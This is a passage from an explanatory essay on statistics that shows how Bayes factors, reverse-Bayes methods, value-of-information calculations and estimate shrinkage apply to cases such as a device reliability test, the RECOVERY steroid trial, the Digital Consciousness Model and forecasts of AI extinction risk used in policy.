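The same conversion helps assess a criticism in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, he calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies see in their real work. If real work followed the same trend from a lower start, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

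More measurements will separate these curves, but slowly at first. Starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months, steady growth completes three doublings in 10.8 months and the accelerating curve in 9.8. That difference is too small to detect when the doubling time is uncertain by up to 10%. After six doublings the gap is nearly five months, which should be detectable, but by then the horizon would be almost at the one-year target.

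## Reporting and using a result that rests on the prior

People with a different prior can still use a prior-driven result if they can replace the analyst's prior with their own. They can do this only if the analyst publishes the evidence separately from the prior.

### Evidence first, then several priors

The Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favor one hypothesis over another, and readers can multiply it by their own prior odds to get posterior odds. The 20 trials without a failure are 8.1 times as probable if the device fails once in a thousand uses as if it fails once in ten, but only 1.2 times as probable as if it fails once in a hundred.

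When a quantity can take many values, the analyst can publish the whole likelihood curve. For the device that takes one formula, $(1-p)^{20}$. For a complicated model, a table of the likelihood at a dozen values does the same job. Readers who won't do the multiplication need a second table, with the posterior under several priors. It should also give the probability each prior assigned to the conclusion before the data, as here for the claim that the failure rate is below 1%:

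| Prior | Before the trials | After the trials | Bayes factor for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 19% | 23 |
| Jeffreys | 6% | 48% | 13 |
| Log-uniform, one in a million to 1 | 67% | 88% | 3.8 |

### The prior inside a Bayes factor

The Bayes factors in the last column differ sixfold, although the data are the same in every row. "Below 1%" and "above 1%" each cover many failure rates, so the probability of the data under each hypothesis is an average over those rates, weighted by the prior. Within "above 1%", the uniform prior puts nearly all its weight on rates at which the device would almost certainly have failed during the test, while the log-uniform prior puts half its weight between 1% and 10%, where the device would often have passed. A Bayes factor is independent of the prior only when each hypothesis specifies a single value, or when the likelihood is constant across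 the values it covers.

Tests for an effect have the same weakness in a more extreme form, as in the earlier example of a result 2.5 standard errors from zero. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, give the general formula. If the measured effect is $z$ standard errors from zero, and the normal prior on the effect has a variance $g$ times the squared standard error, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

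$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+g}}\;\exp\left(\frac{g}{1+g}\cdot\frac{z^2}{2}\right)$$

In the example, the Bayes factor against zero falls from 3.4 when the prior is one standard error wide to 2.2 at 10 standard errors and 0.23 at 100. As the prior widens, the exponential levels off at 22.8 while the fraction in front keeps shrinking. A wide enough prior therefore favours zero whatever the experiment finds. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, or Bartlett's paradox.

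Collecting more data can have the same effect as widening the prior. A hundred times as many observations cut the standard error tenfold, so a prior that was 10 standard errors wide is now 100 wide. If the new result is again 2.5 standard errors from zero, its p-value is still 0.012, but the Bayes factor has gone from 2.2 in favour of an effect to 4.4 against one. The measured effect is now a fortieth of the size expected under the prior, and zero predicts it better. That is a good reason to favour zero only if someone really expected effects of that size. If an analyst picked a wide prior in order to seem neutral, that choice has unintentionally determined the result of the test.

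The formula also has a maximum, at $g=z^2-1$. For this result the maximum is 5.5, reached when the prior's standard deviation is about 2.3 standard errors. No normal prior centred on zero can make the result stronger evidence than that. Held and colleagues warn that the prior which gives the maximum may be unrealistic, so 5.5 is safer as an upper limit than as an estimate.

### Working back to the prior a conclusion needs

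In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good suggested running Bayes' rule backwards. The analyst fixes the conclusion and calculates the prior that would be needed to reach it:

$$\text{prior odds needed}=\frac{\text{posterior odds wanted}}{\text{Bayes factor}}$$

With a Bayes factor of 10, reaching 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1) requires prior odds of at least 1.9 to 1, or a prior probability of at least 66%. Anyone whose prior was below 9% will still think the hypothesis is more likely false than true. For Kipping's Bayes factor of 13 to 1 in favour of rapid abiogenesis, these thresholds are 59% and 7%. For a result 2.5 standard errors from zero, where the Bayes factor is limited to 5.5, 95% confidence requires a prior of at least 77%.

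Good's example was extrasensory perception, where believers and sceptics will never agree on a prior. A person guesses a series of random digits and gets every one right. If extrasensory perception guarantees perfect guessing, each correct digit multiplies the odds in its favour, relative to luck, by ten. After three digits, people whose prior odds were below one in a thousand can still reject the claim. After 20, they would need prior odds below one in $10^{20}$. Hardly anyone would be convinced even then, because secretly seeing the digits would explain the guesses equally well and seems far more likely. Anyone not persuaded by a factor of $10^{20}$ must be comparing the claim with something other than luck.

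The method can also find the lower bound a prior needs to support a conclusion. To be 95% sure that the device's failure rate is below 1%, an engineer would need a log-uniform prior that extends down to about one failure in a trillion uses. Engineers can discuss whether a product could be that reliable, which is a much better subject for argument than the merits of log-uniform priors.

Robert Matthews developed a version for published confidence intervals, called the Analysis of Credibility. For a statistically significant result, it finds the normal prior centred on no effect that is just sceptical enough to bring zero back into the 95% posterior interval. If the published interval runs from $L$ to $U$, that prior has 95% of its probability between $-S$ and $S$, where

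$$S=\frac{(U-L)^2}{4\sqrt{UL}}$$

Held and colleagues apply it to RECOVERY, a large trial of steroids for hospital patients with COVID-19. The drugs lowered the odds of death by an estimated 41%. The interval for the log odds ratio runs from −0.82 to −0.25, which gives $S=0.18$. A sceptic can therefore dismiss the result only with good reason to think that the drugs are unlikely to lower the odds by more than about 16%. Combining the trial with six others gives a smaller estimated benefit, 34%, but lowers the limit to 12%, so the sceptic needs a stronger belief to dismiss the result.

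A method from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland expresses the sceptic's prior as data from imaginary patients. To doubt RECOVERY's result, a sceptic would need contrary evidence equivalent to a trial with two groups of 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each. The real trial had 95 deaths in one group and 283 in the other. A doctor can judge whether earlier experience with steroids provides that much contrary evidence.

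For a result that isn't significant, the calculation finds the prior that a supporter of the treatment would need to find the result convincing. A smaller steroid trial, REMAP-CAP, estimated a benefit, but its interval included zero. Supporters could call that trial convincing if they already expected a reduction in the odds of death between 0% and 85%. Almost any optimist meets that condition, so the trial does little to constrain what people believe.

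Some findings are so new that no outside evidence bears on them. Matthews proposed that such a result should at least lie outside its own sceptical interval, which requires a p-value of 0.013 or less. Leonhard Held's stricter version also allows for the uncertainty of the estimate and requires a p-value of 0.0056 or less.

Working backwards from a conclusion to the prior it requires, and publishing that prior, lets readers judge whether they accept it. Some statisticians object that this invites cheating, since an analyst could choose whichever prior gives the answer they want. That objection would be fair if the analyst then adopted the prior instead of only reporting it as a condition of the conclusion.

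### Consciousness in chickens, chatbots and people

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released the Digital Consciousness Model in January 2026. It estimates the probability that a system has subjective experience, a question with no answer key against which anyone could calibrate the model. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, start every system at a probability of 1/6 and then update in layers:

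- **Indicators.** These are 206 specific properties, such as being made of carbon or solving visual puzzles. Experts gave the probability that the system has each one, except where the answer was obvious, as with carbon, and the team entered it directly.
- **Features.** The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as attention or intelligence.
- **Stances.** Thirteen views of consciousness specify which features count as evidence and how strongly. Some are scientific theories. Others are rules of thumb, for instance that a system is a better candidate if it resembles a living organism, or if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

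The software randomly marks each indicator as present or absent, using the experts' probabilities, then updates the estimate. It repeats this hundreds of times, then combines the results across stances, weighting each stance by how plausible 13 specialists found it.

The team assessed humans, chickens, the leading large language models of 2024, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used fixed scripts to imitate a psychotherapist. The last three columns of the table apply each Bayes factor to other priors.

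| System | Median, from a prior of 1/6 | Bayes factor | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28 | 76% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Chickens | 49% | 4.6 | 34% | 82% | 98% |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 0.43 | 5% | 30% | 79% |
| ELIZA | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.3% | 3% | 21% |

(The paper prints 0.05 for ELIZA, but a fall from 1/6 to 0.6% corresponds to 0.03. For humans with a 50% prior, the team's own run gave 95%.)

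The conclusion that the language models of 2024 were probably not conscious is prior-driven, since a prior of 90% reverses it. Shiller and colleagues say it would be a mistake to conclude that those models had an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it spreads the four systems out visibly on a chart. They would probably have reconsidered it if it had given implausible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA, which is an informal use of Good's method.

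Some readers took the 85% for humans as a sign that the model is broken. The team replies that the model leaves out the best evidence, since people know from introspection that they are conscious. The 85% is meant for someone who learns only the indicators.

The team puts more trust in whether the evidence raises or lowers the probability, and in how the systems rank. All four systems start from the same prior, so only the indicators can separate them. In an appendix, the team reran the model with average priors of 10%, 1/6, 50% and 90%, using both a loosely held and a firmly held version of the 50% prior. The resulting probabilities changed a great deal, but the ranking and the directions held, with one exception. Under one of the 13 stances, the evidence slightly favoured consciousness in language models with the loose 50% prior and slightly opposed it with the firm one. The team suspects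 that uncertainty within that stance caused the difference. But when the model assesses a single system, Bayes' rule uses only the prior's average, so random variation between runs is a likelier cause.

This stability is less reassuring than it looks, because arithmetic nearly guarantees it. If two systems have the same prior odds, the one with the larger Bayes factor always ends up with the higher probability, and a Bayes factor below 1 always lowers the probability. Changing the prior therefore cannot reveal a mistake in the Bayes factors, which also rest on judgement. For every link between layers, the team chose a strength from a nine-point scale and assigned numbers to the points. When they merged the nine points into five, the probability for humans under global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting information throughout a system, fell from about 80% to about 40%.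 That shrinks the Bayes factor from 20 to 3.3, so the evidence still raised the probability, but most of its strength came from the choice of scale.

Another weakness is that the model treats overlapping indicators as separate pieces of evidence once it knows the feature they belong to, although many have a common cause. If it had counted all its evidence twice, the correct Bayes factors would be the square roots of those in the table. The result for humans would then be 52%, and the ranking would stay the same. Uneven double-counting could change the ranking too. The surveys were also small. Sixteen experts answered at least some questions about language models, two answered for chickens, and the team filled in the answers for humans and ELIZA.

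The weights on the stances are a second prior, and the ranking depends on them. Language models score higher than chickens under the stances based on cognitive complexity and on resemblance to a person. The estimate for language models ranges from 2% to 57% depending on the stance. Giving all 13 stances equal weight again produced 8%, but the specialists' average ratings ranged only from 1.7 to 5.9 out of 10, so the two sets of weights were not very different. Individual specialists disagreed far more, rating the biological stance from 0 to 9. One critic argued that the model should treat the weights as highly uncertain instead of fixing them at the averages.

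Another critic thought that existing theories of consciousness are too poor to justify moving far from any prior. The team answered that the model could include this view as another stance in which every feature gives only weak support. All the results would then move towards 1/6 and depend mainly on the choice of prior, consistent with the critic's view.

Some scientists would start with a much lower prior for consciousness in any machine. In a *Nature* article, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi hold that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious. Fleming (2026), a cognitive scientist, objects in *Unconscious by default?* that they count anything a system does as intelligence, and warn against mistaking intelligence for consciousness. No test of what an AI system can do could then count in favour of its being conscious. In Bayesian terms, every such test would have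 a Bayes factor of 1, so the conclusion would match the prior whatever experimenters found. Seth, Block and Tononi also argue that consciousness may depend on biology, and Fleming's objection does not refute that argument.

A later model makes the role of the theory weights easier to see. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories by the level at which they locate consciousness: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism in its environment. The overall probability is

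$$P(C\mid E)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,P(C_i\mid E)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on level $i$ and $P(C_i\mid E)$ is the probability that the system has what that level requires. A healthy adult meets every requirement, so the answer is 1 whatever the weights. For a language model, an optimist might accept most of the evidence about behaviour and computation and concede the other three levels. With a weight of 0.2 on each level, the result is 0.397, almost exactly the combined weight of the two levels that the optimist accepts. Under other weights and other readings of the evidence, the answer runs from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues present this as a demonstration of sensitivity and warn against reading it as a measured range.

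For anyone deciding how to treat AI systems, these models are more useful for identifying where people disagree than for supplying a number. They also go out of date quickly. The 0.43 figure is for systems from 2024, and the team left newer reasoning models for later work.

### Whether to buy more data

Decisions often can't wait until people agree on a prior. Suppose the device's maker can install a backup for \$30,000. Without it, the company will lose \$100,000 if the failure rate is above 1%, and nothing otherwise. The backup is worthwhile if the probability of a rate above 1% is more than 30%. After the 20 trials, that probability is 81% under the uniform prior, 52% under the Jeffreys prior and 12% under the log-uniform prior, so the decision depends on the prior.

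The company could find out more before choosing. The value of perfect information is the expected cost of the best choice now, minus the expected cost if the company could learn the truth first. Under the uniform prior, the best choice now is to install the backup, which costs \$30,000. If the company could learn the truth first, there is an 81% chance it would install the backup, so its expected cost would be \$24,300 and the information is worth \$5,700. The information is worth \$14,400 under the Jeffreys prior and \$8,400 under the log-uniform prior. People who use different priors and disagree about installing the backup can therefore agree to pay up to \$5,700 for a test that would reveal the truth.

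Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less than a perfect one. Here, 200 more trials would usually be enough to settle the decision. If the device passes them all, the probability that its failure rate is above 1% is at most 11% under all three priors, and nobody would buy the backup. If it fails two or more, that probability is above 30% under all three, and everybody would buy it. People using different priors would disagree only after exactly one failure, when the probability would be 35% under the uniform prior and 11% under the log-uniform one.

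Variance shares show which factor contributes most to the uncertainty, but information is valuable only if it could change what someone does. If the law required the backup, further trials would have no value for this decision. It is also not worth collecting more data that cannot identify the quantity, such as more readings from an instrument with an unknown bias.

### Choosing without agreement on the prior

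If the company can't afford a test, it can look for an option that does reasonably well under every defensible prior. Suppose it could also monitor the first devices in use, which would cost \$10,000 and prevent 70% of the losses. The table gives expected costs in thousands of dollars. Regret is the extra expected cost compared with the best option under the same prior.

| Option | Uniform | Jeffreys | Log-uniform | Largest regret |
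|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the backup | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Do nothing | 81 | 52 | 12 | 51 |
| Monitor | 34.3 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 4.3 |

Someone who held the uniform prior would choose the backup, and someone who held the log-uniform prior would do nothing. Monitoring is the best option only under the Jeffreys prior, but it is never more than \$4,300 worse than the best, so both people could accept it as a low-cost compromise.

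The most extreme priors on the list usually set the largest regret, so minimising it can let a prior that nobody believes decide the outcome. Having a reason for every prior on the list therefore matters even more here than in a sensitivity analysis. The method also cannot produce a good compromise if none of the options offers one. Without the monitoring option, for example, the company would install the backup and accept a possible regret of \$18,000.

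### Shrinking an estimate that looks too good

People choosing between many options usually favour the one with the highest estimate, which is often high partly because of error. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011). He recommended treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior for how much good similar projects usually do.

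Suppose comparable projects have an average benefit of 1 unit per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. A well-studied project has an estimated benefit of 3, with a standard error of 0.5, and a speculative one has an estimated benefit of 10, with a standard error of 5. In the normal model, the first estimate gets 80% of the weight and shrinks to 2.6, while the second gets 4% and shrinks to about 1.35. The speculative project's estimated benefit is now about half that of the well-studied project, although its original estimate was more than three times as large.

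Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to extravagant claims. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claimed benefit of $X$ comes with a standard error equally large, the adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{X}{1+X^2}$$

This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100, so past a certain point a larger claim makes the offer less attractive.

GiveWell soon had an example of the kind of error he had in mind. A standard reference work on global health had estimated that a treatment for intestinal worms cost about \$3.40 per year of healthy life gained. GiveWell found mistakes in the underlying spreadsheet, and correcting them raised the estimate to more than \$300.

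The adjustment is itself driven by the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the speculative project's estimate shrinks only to 5.5, and the project again ranks above the well-studied one. A heavy-tailed prior would also shrink large estimates less than a normal prior does. Past evaluations of health charities offer some guide to how wide the prior should be, but no such record exists for projects meant to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe, so anyone who adjusts estimates for those projects should show the ranking under at least two widths.

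### Extinction probabilities in public policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using one kind of prior-driven estimate, the probability of human extinction by AI, to inform policy. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a forecast. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The third is subjective judgement, and they see no way to tell whether anybody's judgement about this question is any good.

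Forecasters' good records on other questions don't reassure critics, because those questions mostly concern ordinary events in the near future. Exaggerating a small risk barely worsens a forecaster's score. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that almost never happen, about 300 forecasts must resolve without one happening before the record looks suspicious at the 5% level. Critics also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could accept without sharing a forecaster's intuitions.

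In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among subject experts and 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

The blogger Scott Alexander had defended such numbers earlier that year, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that a probability for a one-off event is a concise way to state a belief, and that people who have been right about many different one-off events deserve some trust about the next. This is a good reason to let people state probabilities, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people's records on common events are weak evidence of their skill with rare ones.

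A stronger reply is that policymakers can't avoid the question by refusing to put a number on it. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. It can at least calculate the risk at which a policy breaks even. Suppose a policy costs \$10 billion and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values the harm at \$100 trillion. The policy breaks even at a risk of 0.1%. Both medians from the tournament are higher than that, so their eightfold disagreement doesn't change the decision. If the policy costs \$200 billion, the break-even risk is 2%, which lies between the two medians, so the decision is prior-driven.

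This is Good's method applied to a budget, and nobody has to give an exact probability. It fails if people consider the harm so bad that any conceivable risk of it justifies any cost. Karnofsky proposed his adjustment in response to that kind of argument.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again rejected cost–benefit calculations based on the probability of catastrophe. They recommended robust policies, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. They emphasised resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They also wanted governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for example by funding research on risks and requiring companies to report incidents. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% could support most of these recommendations.

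Such a person might also want a halt to the training of more powerful models. A halt would do a lot of harm if the risk is negligible and a lot of good if it is high, so it cannot be robust across the range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it for that reason. But rejecting a halt is also a bet that the risk is low, and anyone who rejects it has to defend that bet, whatever method they used to decide.
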